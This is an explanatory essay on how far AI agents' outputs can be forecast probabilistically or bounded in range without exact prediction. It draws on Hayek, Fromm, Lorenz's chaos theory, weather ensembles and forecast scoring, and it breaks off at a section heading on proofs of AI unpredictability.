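# Predicting the likely outputs and the output range of complex AI systems without exact prediction

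## What is claimed when exact prediction is given up

Predicting an AI system means stating, before it runs, something about what it will produce or do. A prediction may be exact, down to the word, or looser, such as a probability, a range or a tendency. Developers make predictions when they decide whether to release a system, and regulators, insurers and customers then rely on them. Developers usually can't make exact predictions for the most capable systems, so the question is how useful the looser ones are.

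The usual comparison is with the weather. Nobody can say in October what the temperature in Oslo will be at noon on 14 March, but forecasters can predict tomorrow's weather well, and they can rule out 40°C in January. AI systems may likewise be unpredictable in detail, fairly predictable in the short term, and confined to a range in the long run. Whether the comparison holds depends on how these systems work and on what someone still claims after giving up exact prediction.

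### Language models and agents

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and continues it. Developers build it through deep learning rather than by writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the method roughly as follows. A network of simple processing units works through a very large set of examples, and when it makes mistakes, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, called the model's weights. A finished model contains no line that reads "approve refunds under £50". Its handling of refunds is encoded somewhere in its weights, and developers understand those inner workings poorly.

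Text passes through the model in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, the surrounding software draws one of them, and that token joins the text from which the next step starts. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

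The chance of predicting a reply exactly falls quickly with its length, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. Suppose a forecaster knows the most likely token at each step, and that token always has a 99% chance. A reply of 100 tokens then matches the forecast word for word about 37% of the time, and a reply of 1,000 tokens about 4 times in 100,000.

Operators can reduce the randomness in a model's output by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't. Horace He tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines. He gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, the most common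 of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition changes the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many other people are using the service, and the batch size changes the order in which the chips add. Other people's requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. After He replaced the routines with versions unaffected by batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the new routines took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, up from 26.

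This part of the unpredictability can be removed. An assessor who has the model, the exact prompt and the corrected software can predict the answer perfectly by running the model once and recording the output. The assessor can't do this for next month's prompts, because they aren't available yet.

Agents make prediction harder. An agent is a language model that software has connected to tools, such as a search engine, a customer database or a payment system. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for many rounds and with little human oversight. The model's outputs are therefore actions, and its next input depends partly on what those actions did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats agents as a heightened risk because people have less chance to step in before a mistake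 causes harm.

### Four kinds of prediction

In this invented example, an online shop has an AI agent that answers complaints and can issue refunds. A customer writes that a £38 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The example is enough to separate four things people mean by predicting the agent.

An exact prediction specifies a single output, such as the full wording of the agent's reply and a £38 refund, and is false if even one word differs.

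A probabilistic forecast gives the probability of each possible output. For messages like this one, the forecast might be that the agent refunds the full price in 90% of cases, asks for a photograph in 7%, passes the customer to a human in 2% and refuses in 1%. A single reply can't refute this forecast, since even a refusal should occur one time in a hundred. A checker has to compare the stated probabilities with the observed frequencies across many similar messages. Forecasters call the agreement between the two calibration.

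An output range is a set that the outputs will stay within. For example, a shop might claim that its model will refund between £0 and £200, whatever a customer writes. A single refund of £201 would prove the claim false. The claim's reliability depends on how the limit is enforced. If the payment software rejects any refund above £200, the limit holds however strangely the model behaves. If the shop has only written the limit into the model's instructions, the claim is a prediction that the model will follow them.

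A pattern prediction describes how outputs vary with circumstances, without giving numbers. For example, we might predict that a customer service agent will grant refunds less readily as the sum grows, and will ask for evidence more often when the customer gives no order number. Such a prediction applies even to products and complaints that nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't settle whether the agent will refund a particular kettle.

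For the Feynman answers, predicting the most common full text would have been correct 78 times in 1,000. Predicting Queens as the birthplace would have been correct 992 times, and predicting somewhere in New York would have been correct every time, though this last prediction specifies very little about what the model will write.

### The argument in four premises

The case for assessing AI systems without exact prediction comes to this:

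1. Exact prediction of a complex system fails.
2. Over a short period, an observer can estimate the system's likely outputs.
3. Over a long period, the system's behaviour stays within a range that its structure and its conditions fix.
4. Likely outputs and a range are enough for assessment.

Premise 1 provides the motivation, but the other three premises could be true without it. A shop that could compute every reply in advance would still want to know how often its agent refuses valid claims. Premise 1 also has exceptions, such as the 1,000 identical Feynman answers. It holds when the inputs do not exist yet, as in most cases of practical interest, and there are also proofs of stronger versions.

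Premises 2 and 3 both depend on a timescale. The weather has one, but a refund agent has at least three: tokens within a reply, exchanges within a conversation, and months of deployment (use by real customers rather than testing). "A short period" could therefore mean the next sentence or the next week. "A long period" is more ambiguous, because it covers two quite different situations. Over a year of separate conversations, chance variations largely cancel, as they do over many coin tosses, so the share of approvals may be steady even though each conversation is uncertain. In a single conversation of a hundred exchanges, each reply feeds into the next, and the variations are not guaranteed to cancel. Evidence that an agent is steady across many conversations is therefore not evidence that it will be steady within a long one.

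A further worry about premise 2 is that most of what anyone knows about a new model comes from tests before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on such tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. An estimate of likely outputs can therefore be accurate under test conditions but wrong once customers use the system.

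Premise 4 concerns what assessors need. Someone budgeting for refunds needs totals, but a forecast of typical actions, even a well-calibrated one, would not help much in deciding whether an agent may control a chemical plant. That decision requires knowing about the single worst action. Whether "likely outputs and a range" are enough therefore depends on the decision and on how narrow the range is.

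### Fromm on engineered systems

Jochen Fromm made the core of this argument for software in 2006, in *On Engineering and Emergence*. He wrote about multi-agent systems, which are programs in which many simple software agents follow local rules and interact, somewhat like ants in a colony. The engineer writes the local rules but wants a particular behaviour from the whole system, and there is no general method for getting from one to the other. Fromm asked how far anyone can predict such a system.

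Fromm took his answer from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Such a system may still settle near an attractor, a set of states that it approaches and then does not leave. Fromm argued that over very short times, an observer can use the equations to predict the system's path. Over very long times, the observer can give its average position, somewhere on the attractor. Prediction is hardest at intermediate times, when the observer cannot say where on the attractor the system is. Similarly, weather forecasters do well for the next day and can roughly describe each season, but they do badly in between.

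This is right about the weather, but the comparison changes the question. The forecaster predicts the state of the weather for tomorrow but only an average for next summer. The exact state on a day next summer is no easier to predict than the state three weeks from now, and the long run looks easy because people ask only for an average. For the refund agent, the easy questions would be what it replies next and what share of requests it approves in a year, and the hard one would be how a particular dispute stands after twenty exchanges.

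According to Fromm, engineers can expect to know roughly what roles the agents will take and what kinds of collective behaviour will appear, but not when or where. Fromm concluded that building such systems makes sense only if we can "predict the amount of unpredictability". In the refund example, the shop must know, rather than guess, how wide to make its range.

The step from chaotic equations to software agents is an analogy, and one of Fromm's own examples shows how it can go wrong. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, a small pattern called a blinker alternates until something disturbs it. If a moving pattern collides with it, a cell that had been flashing may freeze permanently. An observer who had watched that cell flash for a million steps would have had excellent evidence for the false conclusion that it would always do so. Fromm also held that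 the more autonomous an agent is, the less its builder can guarantee its function within the larger system. He proposed studying each artificial system as scientists study nature, with hypotheses, simulations and revisions, but warned that this does not guarantee success. On this view, premise 3 has to be established separately for each system and does not follow from complexity alone.

### Hayek on patterns

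The economist Friedrich Hayek had reached a similar position half a century earlier while thinking about markets. His *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) objected to judging every science by classical physics. He argued that other fields may have to proceed differently because their situation differs, not because they are less advanced.

*Quotation of the Day* (DBx, 2017) reproduces a passage from the article in which Hayek asked what counts as a prediction. People readily call the statement that the moon will be full at a given second tomorrow a prediction, but they hesitate to use the word for the statement that it will not be full tomorrow. Hayek thought the two differed only in degree. A traveller who learns that there is no water along the route has learned something more important than most positive facts about it. A prediction gets its content from what it excludes, so "either x or y or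 z will happen" is also a prediction. So is a statement that rules out just one conceivable event, because that event may occur and prove the statement false.

Hayek (1964), in *The theory of complex phenomena*, developed this into an account of pattern prediction. For Hayek, a theory is like a set of equations with blanks, and filling every blank with a measured value lets us derive a particular event. A market has far too many blanks to fill, so the equations stay "algebraic", and an economist can derive from them only the kind of order that will appear.

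Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015), a study of Hayek's method, distinguishes two reasons a prediction can fall short. A scientist may have the right equations but lack the values to put in them, which is a data problem, or the equations themselves may lack terms, which is a theory problem. Hayek wrote mainly about the data problem, but language models mainly present the theory problem. The developer knows every weight exactly, as no economist will ever know a market, but has no theory for deriving the refunds from the weights. Some data is missing too, because the developer doesn't know what customers will write. On Scheall's reading, gaps in the theory leave gaps even in the predicted pattern.

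A tester can set aside the theory problem, sample the model's outputs and count how often each kind occurs. Hayek would have doubted this approach, because he argued that statistics teach us little about a population of computers unless we also have the code they run. Language models are easier to sample than most subjects, since a tester can put the same question to one ten thousand times. But counting doesn't explain why the outputs occur at those frequencies, and without that explanation the tester has trouble predicting which changes in conditions will change the frequencies.

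Hayek's definition of a complex order contains the same caution. Its general features recur, he wrote, "so long as the general structure…is preserved". *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* spells out that a complete theory would therefore include how much can change before the order gives way to a different one, or to none. Without that, a failed prediction is easy to excuse. Suppose the prediction was that the shop's agent would refuse at most 2% of valid claims, and in December it refuses 6%. The developer can answer that Christmas customers are unusual and that the prediction was about ordinary ones. Philosophers of science have long known that a determined defender can rescue any theory in this way. The practical way to prevent this is to state in the prediction, beforehand, which conditions it covers, including whether it covers December.

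### Width against content

A prediction is less likely to be wrong if it excludes fewer events. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* describes a scale for how much a prediction excludes, from degree 0 if it excludes nothing to degree 1 if it excludes every possible event but one. Scheall offers no formula for the degree, but in a simple case we can count the excluded events.

Suppose the shop will receive 1,000 refund requests next month, and the agent has a 90% chance of approving each one, independently of the others. The number of approvals can be any of the 1,001 totals from 0 to 1,000, and a forecast can rule out at most 1,000 of them.

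| Forecast of approvals | Totals excluded | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 900 | 1,000 | about 4% |
| 880 to 920 | 960 | about 97% |
| 850 to 950 | 900 | over 99.999% |
| 0 to 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The last forecast cannot be wrong, but the shop learns nothing from it that it didn't know before it had an agent. The step from the first row to the second is the attractive one, because it gives up 40 exclusions out of 1,000 and replaces a forecast that is nearly always wrong with one that is nearly always right. If this were generally possible with AI systems, losing exact prediction would hardly matter.

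The right-hand column, however, holds only if the approval rate stays at 90%. If a supplier changes the kettles and the agent approves only 80% of the new complaints, the total will fall near 800 and the first three forecasts will almost certainly all be wrong. A forecaster who fears such changes can widen the range to 700 to 950, but the forecast will then be less informative to the shop in ordinary months.

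Counting exclusions also wrongly treats them all as equal. A range of 300 to 1,000 excludes 300 totals that nobody expected. Sharpness is how narrow a forecast is, and so how much it rules out. A fairer test of it is whether the forecast beats the guess that next month will be like the last one. Some exclusions also matter more than others. A forecast of 880 to 920 is sharp about the total, but it leaves open whether the hundred or so customers who got nothing had valid claims, and whether one of the others received £20,000 for a kettle. The £200 limit rules out the £20,000 payment but doesn't narrow the range of totals, so a shop that worries about both the total and oversized payments needs both predictions.

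## Weather forecasts and climate ranges

Meteorologists already make predictions the way the four premises propose for AI systems. They forecast the next few days in probabilities and describe the distant future as a range of typical conditions. Much of the theory behind both practices comes from Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who also worked out where each fails.

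### Chaos in three equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, looked for the simplest equations whose solutions never settle down and never repeat. He started from a layer of fluid heated from below, in which warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again, and he cut the description down to three numbers. The number x measures how strongly the fluid circulates, y is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and z measures how far the temperature departs from an even decline with height. They change at these rates:

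dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The constants σ, ρ and β describe the fluid, the strength of the heating and the shape of the circulating cells. Lorenz set them to 10, 28 and 8/3. The equations contain no randomness, so the same three starting values always lead to the same future.

Lorenz began his computer run with the fluid almost at rest and used time steps of 0.01. The circulation grew, overshot and reversed, and by step 85 it had nearly settled. It then moved around a steady flow in slowly growing swings for more than 1,500 steps. Near step 1,650 the fluid reversed direction, and from then on it kept reversing at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after three or more. Someone who watched only the first 1,600 steps would have had no reason to expect these irregular reversals.

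To find the source of the irregularity, Lorenz listed the successive peaks of z. Each peak almost exactly determined the next, and he replaced the relation between them with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below ½, and otherwise double it and subtract the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, repeating forever. Starting from 0.201, it gives almost the same numbers for a while, but the ninth is 0.912 instead of 0.4 because the initial error of 0.001 has doubled nine times. Such growth makes a system chaotic, even though the rule involves no randomness.

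Lorenz also argued more generally that a system that stays within a finite region and never repeats itself must have nearby states that separate. Such a system must eventually come back very close to an earlier state, and if nearby states stayed together, it would then follow its old path and repeat itself. For the weather, this means that if two days looked alike to within the accuracy of the instruments but different weather followed, no method that relied on those measurements could have been right both times. Lorenz admitted that the atmosphere may be too varied for such a pair of days to have occurred yet.

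### How far ahead a forecast can reach

While an error is small, it grows on average at an exponential rate:

error at time t ≈ initial error × e^(λt)

Mathematicians call λ the largest Lyapunov exponent. *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* (Magri, Novoa and Özalp, 2026) describes measuring it by running two copies of the system from almost the same state, plotting the logarithm of the distance between them against time, and taking the slope of the straight part of the curve. The paper gives a λ of 0.905 for Lorenz's equations. *Machine-Precision Prediction of Low-Dimensional Chaotic Systems from Noise-Free Data* (2025) gives 0.906, averaged over 100,000 runs.

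With λ at about 0.9, the time an error takes to reach size 1 is the natural logarithm of 1/(initial error), divided by 0.9.

| Initial error | Time until the error reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| one millionth | about 15 units |
| one billionth | about 23 units |
| one trillionth | about 31 units |

One swing of the fluid takes about 0.7 time units, so a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast from about 22 swings to about 33. Doubling the original horizon takes a measurement a million times more precise. The forecaster can reach any horizon this way, but about every 11 additional swings require another thousandfold improvement in precision.

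The atmosphere may not offer even that. Lorenz's three equations describe circulation at a single scale, whereas a cyclone a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, which contain eddies, and all of these affect one another. In 1969 Lorenz argued that such a flow has a fixed forecast horizon. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument through a forecaster who keeps asking for bigger computers. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 km wide in the best global models when Palmer wrote, and treats the air within each box as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect and that the model forecasts cyclones well for seven days, so that all the error comes from the boxes. A computer that halves the boxes confines the error to smaller eddies, but errors in smaller eddies grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the new computer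 adds only half of seven days, and the next one a quarter:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the forecast horizon. Lorenz wrote that the time before a forecast fails completely "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". The limit would disappear only if the initial error were exactly zero, which no observer will ever achieve.

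Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave in this way. Palmer notes that the question is related to one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The main objection to the 1969 calculation, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but stressed results for a pattern of turbulence usually associated with three dimensions. In practice, the smallest eddies may not be what limits a forecast. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied ensembles of simulations of two winter storms and found the largest initial errors at the longest wavelengths, which suggests that such forecasts often fail because of errors in the large-scale pattern.

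The practical limit is less disputed. Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, estimated that small-scale errors would produce temperature errors of about one degree in the larger weather patterns within a day or so, and that these would then double every three days. At that rate one degree would become 16 in twelve days, but the growth slows sooner, once the forecast is about as good as a realistic weather map picked at random. Lorenz put the limit for predicting day-to-day weather at a few weeks.

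*Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives the usual limit on weather prediction as about two weeks, but notes that this applies to the large-scale pressure pattern in the middle of the atmosphere. The limit is one to three days for the intensity of a mature tropical cyclone and one or two days for local rainfall. The length of the "short period" in premise 2 therefore depends on what is being forecast, even for the weather. Similarly, a horizon measured for an AI agent's monthly approval rate would be little help in judging how far ahead the outcome of a single dispute can be predicted.

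### Ensembles

Forecasters don't know the exact state of the atmosphere, so they run their models repeatedly, typically 50 times, from slightly different starting states that all fit the observations. This set of forecasts is called an ensemble. If 35 of the 50 runs show rain in Oslo on Thursday, the raw forecast is a 70% chance of rain.

The spread of the runs shows how predictable the weather is on that day. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's equations by following a small ring of starting states. The ring doesn't grow at all when it starts from some places on the attractor, but from others it stretches until nobody can say which way the fluid will be circulating. The average growth rate of 0.9 doesn't show this difference. Forecasters can therefore use an ensemble to identify the days when they should trust their forecast less, which they can't do with an average error figure.

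Uncertainty comes from differences in the starting state and also from clouds, small mountains and ocean mixing, which the model's grid boxes leave out. Modellers used to represent their effects with fixed formulas. Since 1999 weather services have increasingly added random variation to the formulas, because the same large-scale conditions can occur with different small-scale ones.

A probability is often enough for a decision. Suppose an aid agency can spend £100,000 to send supplies ahead of a possible flood, and that doing so would prevent £500,000 of losses if the flood came. Acting early pays on average when the chance of a flood is above 20% (100,000/500,000). Palmer describes agencies that used to wait for the disaster but now set such a threshold in advance and act once the ensemble's probability exceeds it. This is the most convincing case for premise 4. The agency doesn't need to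 know whether the flood will come, but it does need floods to occur about 20% of the time when the forecast gives a 20% chance.

### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is the first thing to check. It should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but adds no information for anyone who already knows how often it rains there.

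The Brier score also rewards sharpness. It is the average, over all days, of the squared difference between the stated probability of rain p and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of rain is q, the expected score for stating p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p equals q, so a forecaster can't expect to improve the score by exaggerating.

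A forecast's score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose rain in this town comes in spells, with a 60% chance of rain after a wet day and about 17% after a dry one. The simplest baseline is persistence, the forecast that tomorrow will be like today.

| Forecast for tomorrow | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.210 |
| 100% after a wet day, 0% after a dry one (persistence) | 0.240 |
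| 60% after a wet day, 17% after a dry one | 0.171 |
| a calibrated forecaster: 50% on half of all days, 10% on the rest | 0.170 |

Forecasters measure skill as the fraction by which a forecast's score improves on a baseline's score. The calibrated forecaster in the last row has a skill of 29% over plain persistence and 19% over the long-run average, but less than 1% over a baseline that uses only the current weather and how often rain follows rain. The choice of baseline can thus decide whether a method looks useful, so a fair test uses the strongest simple baseline available. For the refund agent, that would be last month's approval rate, adjusted for how much the rate usually moves.

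Rare events need particular care. If an event happens once in 1,000 cases, a forecaster who always gives it a zero chance gets a Brier score of 0.001, close to the perfect score of 0, but misses every occurrence.

### Forecasts from learned models

By the end of 2025, weather services were running ensembles from neural networks alongside those from physical equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a neural-network ensemble into operation in July 2025 and reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on many measures, including surface temperature. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 and reported 18 to 24 hours of additional forecast skill over its older ensemble. These self-reported gains are large for a mature field, but a day's improvement does not change the two-week limit.

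A neural network that forecasts the weather is about as opaque as a language model. Forecasters could adopt it anyway because they can score its output against the actual weather several times a day without knowing why it works.

Palmer describes a 2023 experiment that shows what such scoring can miss. Tobias Selz and George Craig compared how errors grow in physics-based models and in Pangu, a neural network. They took a realistic difference between two starting states and divided it by 1,000. The tiny differences grew quickly in the physics-based models, as the theory predicts, but not in Pangu. Pangu had learned from weather maps on which the small-scale errors were already about as large as they can be, so nothing in its training data showed how smaller ones grow. Its everyday forecasts were good, but their quality did not show how it would behave under conditions absent from its training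 data.

### Why a chaotic system can stay inside a ball

Chaos sounds as if it should rule out any lasting limit on where a system goes. In Lorenz's equations it doesn't, and the proof takes only a few lines. Define

V = x² + y² + (z − σ − ρ)²

This is the squared distance of the state from the point (0, 0, σ + ρ), which is (0, 0, 38) for Lorenz's constants. If V falls whenever it is large, the state can't wander off to infinity. By the chain rule, half the rate of change of V is

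½ dV/dt = x(dx/dt) + y(dy/dt) + (z − σ − ρ)(dz/dt)

Putting in the three equations gives

σxy − σx² + ρxy − xyz − y² + xyz − βz² − (σ + ρ)xy + β(σ + ρ)z

The two xyz terms cancel, and so do the xy terms. These are the terms that couple the three numbers and make the system chaotic, and they contribute nothing to the growth of V. What remains is

½ dV/dt = −σx² − y² − βz² + β(σ + ρ)z

The last term can push the state outwards, but it grows only in proportion to z, while the terms with minus signs grow with the squares of x, y and z. Far enough out, the squares win. Completing the square shows exactly where:

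½ dV/dt = −σx² − y² − β(z − (σ + ρ)/2)² + β(σ + ρ)²/4

This is positive only inside the ellipsoid σx² + y² + β(z − 19)² < 963, which extends about 10 from its centre in the x direction, 31 in y and 19 in z. No point of the ellipsoid is farther than about 39.2 from (0, 0, 38), so a ball of radius 40 around that point contains the whole ellipsoid. Outside the ball, V falls at a rate that stays above some fixed positive amount, so every trajectory enters the ball within a finite time. V is also falling on the ball's surface, so no trajectory can leave.

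Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger set this result as an exercise in *Introduction to Dynamical Systems and Chaotic Systems*, and a Harvard University lecture note proves it with an ellipsoid instead of the ball. Lorenz stated the general principle that a system ends up trapped if, beyond some level, friction and similar losses remove energy faster than the heating can supply it.

The proof doesn't involve computing a trajectory, so errors in the starting state don't affect it. A forecaster who has no idea what state the fluid will be in after 1,000 time units can still be certain that the state will be inside the ball. Premises 1 and 3 can therefore both be true of the same system.

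The ball is also a fairly loose bound. It allows x to range from −40 to 40, but the solutions eventually stay between about −20 and 20. A bound that holds with certainty is often wider than the behaviour it contains, and narrowing it takes more knowledge of the system.

### Long-run averages and two kinds of prediction

Inside the ball, the trajectories converge on a much thinner set. Venturi shows in *Lorenz equations* that any volume of starting states shrinks to e^(−(σ + β + 1)t) of its original size after time t. With Lorenz's constants, about 0.00007 of the volume remains after a single swing. The flow separates nearby states in one direction and squeezes them together in another. The set they approach, called the attractor, has no volume and is shaped like two wings, one for each direction of circulation.

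The attractor gives the system long-run statistics. The three equations stay the same if x and y both change sign, so over a long run the fluid spends as much time circulating one way as the other. The best forecast for a distant moment is therefore a 50% probability for each direction, and this stays correct however far ahead the forecast looks. Magri and colleagues assume, as is usual, that the system is ergodic, meaning that one very long run gives the same averages as many runs from different starting states.

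Lorenz did not think this assumption was safe for the real climate. He called a system transitive if it has only one set of long-run statistics, and intransitive if it has several and which one lasts forever depends on chance. Almost intransitive systems, which he placed between the two, keep one set of statistics for a long time and then switch to another. Someone who has watched such a system for a long time has good statistics for its current regime, but not necessarily for others.

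He also distinguished two kinds of climate prediction that are often confused. The first is about the order of events, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second is about how the statistics depend on conditions, such as how they would differ if the atmosphere held twice as much carbon dioxide. This second prediction is a forecast of what will happen only if someone also predicts that the carbon dioxide will double.

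For the refund agent, a prediction of the first kind would give the share of requests it approves in December. A prediction of the second kind would give how that share would change if the shop rewrote the agent's instructions. So even the long-run average in Fromm's comparison depends on conditions that someone has to know or forecast. Averaging also doesn't make predictions of the first kind possible indefinitely far ahead. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten.

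Slow change can make one kind of prediction easier and the other harder. Sea surface temperature changes slowly, which may help a forecaster say how the coming season will differ from the average. But it also makes one season a poor sample of the long-run climate, so a modeller needs a much longer simulation to see the effect of changed conditions. Similarly, an AI agent whose behaviour hardly changes from week to week is easy to forecast by assuming next week will be like this one, but many weeks of records may amount to little more than one observation of how it behaves under one set of conditions.

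### What the bound depends on

The proof for the Lorenz equations uses three ingredients, and changing any of them changes the result.

The damping terms −σx, −y and −βz pull the state back. Without them, every term in dV/dt cancels, so V stays constant and the system stays at its starting distance from (0, 0, 38). No single range would then cover all starting states. In the refund example, the £200 limit in the payment software constrains refunds as damping constrains the state. Nobody has derived a comparable constraint on the agent's wording from its weights.

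The outside conditions must also be fixed or known. The smallest radius the proof allows is about 1.03 × (σ + ρ), so if the heating ρ rises from 28 to 56, the radius rises from about 39 to about 68. The behaviour inside the ball can change more abruptly than the ball's size. All motion dies out when ρ is below 1. According to Lorenz, steady circulation becomes unstable once ρ passes 24.74. A tester who ran the fluid at ρ = 20 would see it settle into a steady flow and would have no evidence of the irregular reversals at ρ = 28.

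Finally, the equations must be nearly right for the bound to apply to a real system. The proof that the ball contains the solutions of Lorenz's three equations is beyond doubt, but it doesn't establish anything certain about an actual tank of water. Lorenz warned that the solutions could not be expected to resemble real convection once it becomes strong, because he had left out so much detail.

### The heatwave of 2021

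Climatologists usually have no proof of an upper limit on the temperature at a given place, so they estimate one from records. They take the highest temperature from each year and fit an extreme-value distribution to these values. For temperature, the fitted distribution normally has an upper end point, above which the probability is zero.

In late June 2021, a heatwave struck the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above the previous Canadian record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip and colleagues (2022) fitted such curves to the region's records up to 2020. Even after they allowed for global warming, the 2021 temperatures were above the curves' upper limit, so the method classed the heatwave as impossible. When they included 2021 in the fit, they estimated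 that such a heatwave would occur roughly once in 1,000 years in the climate of the time, with very wide uncertainty.

Zeder and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of a short observational record on the statistics of temperature extremes*, tested the method on simulated climates and found that it tends to put extreme temperatures too low when the record is short. The hottest days depend on rare combinations of conditions, such as a stationary area of high pressure over dry ground, and a few decades may not contain the worst combination. Bad luck may therefore not fully explain the underestimates, even though a rare event is always happening somewhere on Earth.

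Forecasts over days and weeks did much better. *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* (White and colleagues, 2023) reports that weather forecasts gave advance notice, and that longer-range forecasts showed a raised chance of extreme heat 10 to 20 days ahead. So probabilistic forecasting (premise 2) worked in a case where the range (premise 3) had failed.

The end point of a fitted curve and the ball around the Lorenz attractor are both upper limits, but the reasons for trusting them are very different. The ball follows from a mechanism that gets stronger the farther out the system goes, while the end point comes from past observations and an assumed shape for the part of the curve where there are none. If a developer says that an agent has never paid out more than £150 in a million conversations and so will never pay out £200, that claim has the same kind of basis as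 the end point.

### Tipping points

A range can also fail because the system moves to a different regime. Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* quotes an old remark by Lorenz about equations, some simple and some complicated, whose solutions follow one pattern for a long time and then switch quite suddenly to another. Ice ages may be an example. Ice reflects sunlight, so a colder Earth with more ice absorbs less heat and stays cold, while a warmer Earth with less ice stays warm. Some of the simplest climate models therefore have two steady states, one with large ice sheets and one without.

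Persistence does very well in such a system. Lorenz remarked that one can make an excellent forecast for a century ahead by predicting that the next ice age will not have begun. That forecast will almost certainly be right, but a forecaster relying on persistence would make it just as confidently right before the ice returned, when it would be wrong. A good record against the baseline is no evidence about the transition, because no transition occurred during that record.

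A temperature range that covers both ice ages and warm periods still holds after a tipping point, but it is too wide for a farmer to plan with. A narrower, more useful range is valid only within one regime, and the formulas behind it may also fail when the climate leaves that regime. Lorenz gave the example of a formula that links the Earth's average reflectivity to its temperature. Modellers had fitted it to observations from a warm period, because no others existed, and he warned against relying on it for an ice age.

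### When the equations are slightly wrong

Ensembles deal with uncertainty about the starting state. Frigg, Bradley, Du and Smith (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, argued that they don't deal with errors in the equations, and that even a small one can make the probabilities worthless. Their example is a population of fish in a pond, which we can write as a number p between 0 and 1. Let u stand for p(1 − p). The forecaster's model and the true rule for the next value of p are

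model: 4u

truth: 3.92u + 0.32u²

The two never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step, so someone checking the model one step at a time might well accept it. Suppose the forecaster knows that p starts between 0.2999 and 0.3001 and runs an ensemble across that interval. After eight steps, the model's runs lie between about 0.42 and 0.48, while the values that can actually occur lie between about 0.32 and 0.37. The forecaster has therefore given zero probability to every possible value, and running more members or measuring the starting value more accurately would only narrow the wrong range.

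Frigg and his co-authors concluded that people making decisions should not treat probabilities from imperfect nonlinear models, particularly those used for climate projections, as real odds. Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that the example doesn't settle what climate models can do, because the danger depends on which quantity is being predicted and over what period. Most climate projections estimate how averages respond to a change in conditions, whereas the fish forecast predicts a particular state. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, added that the mathematics does not show such extreme sensitivity to be common among nonlinear models. The fish example proves that the failure is possible, but this isn't enough to conclude that a given model suffers from it.

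The objectors are right that there is no general theorem here, and the fish example supports them in one respect. Both rules always keep p between 0 and 1, so the model's outer range is exactly right even though its eight-step probabilities are useless. But averages can also be wrong. Palmer shows that adding noise to Lorenz's equations makes the fluid keep circulating in one direction for longer, which changes a long-run statistic. He also argues that leaving out such randomness contributes to long-term errors in climate models.

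Weather forecasters avoid this problem mostly through practice. Their equations are wrong too, but every year they can compare thousands of probabilities with the actual weather. If events they give a 70% chance happen only 60% of the time, they can adjust their forecasts. Nobody can correct a projection of the climate in 2080 this way, because it will have a single outcome, long after the decisions that depended on it. Predicting the behavior of a refund agent that handles 1,000 requests a month is closer to forecasting the weather, as long as the shop keeps the same model and instructions long enough to compare the predictions with the results.

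## Proofs that AI cannot be predicted, and what they rule out

Several writers claim to have proved that AI systems cannot be predicted once they are capable enough, whereas nobody has proved that the weather has a fixed forecast horizon. If these proofs covered every kind of prediction, they would rule out premises 2 and 3 as well as exact prediction, leaving little to assess.

### Yampolskiy's proof

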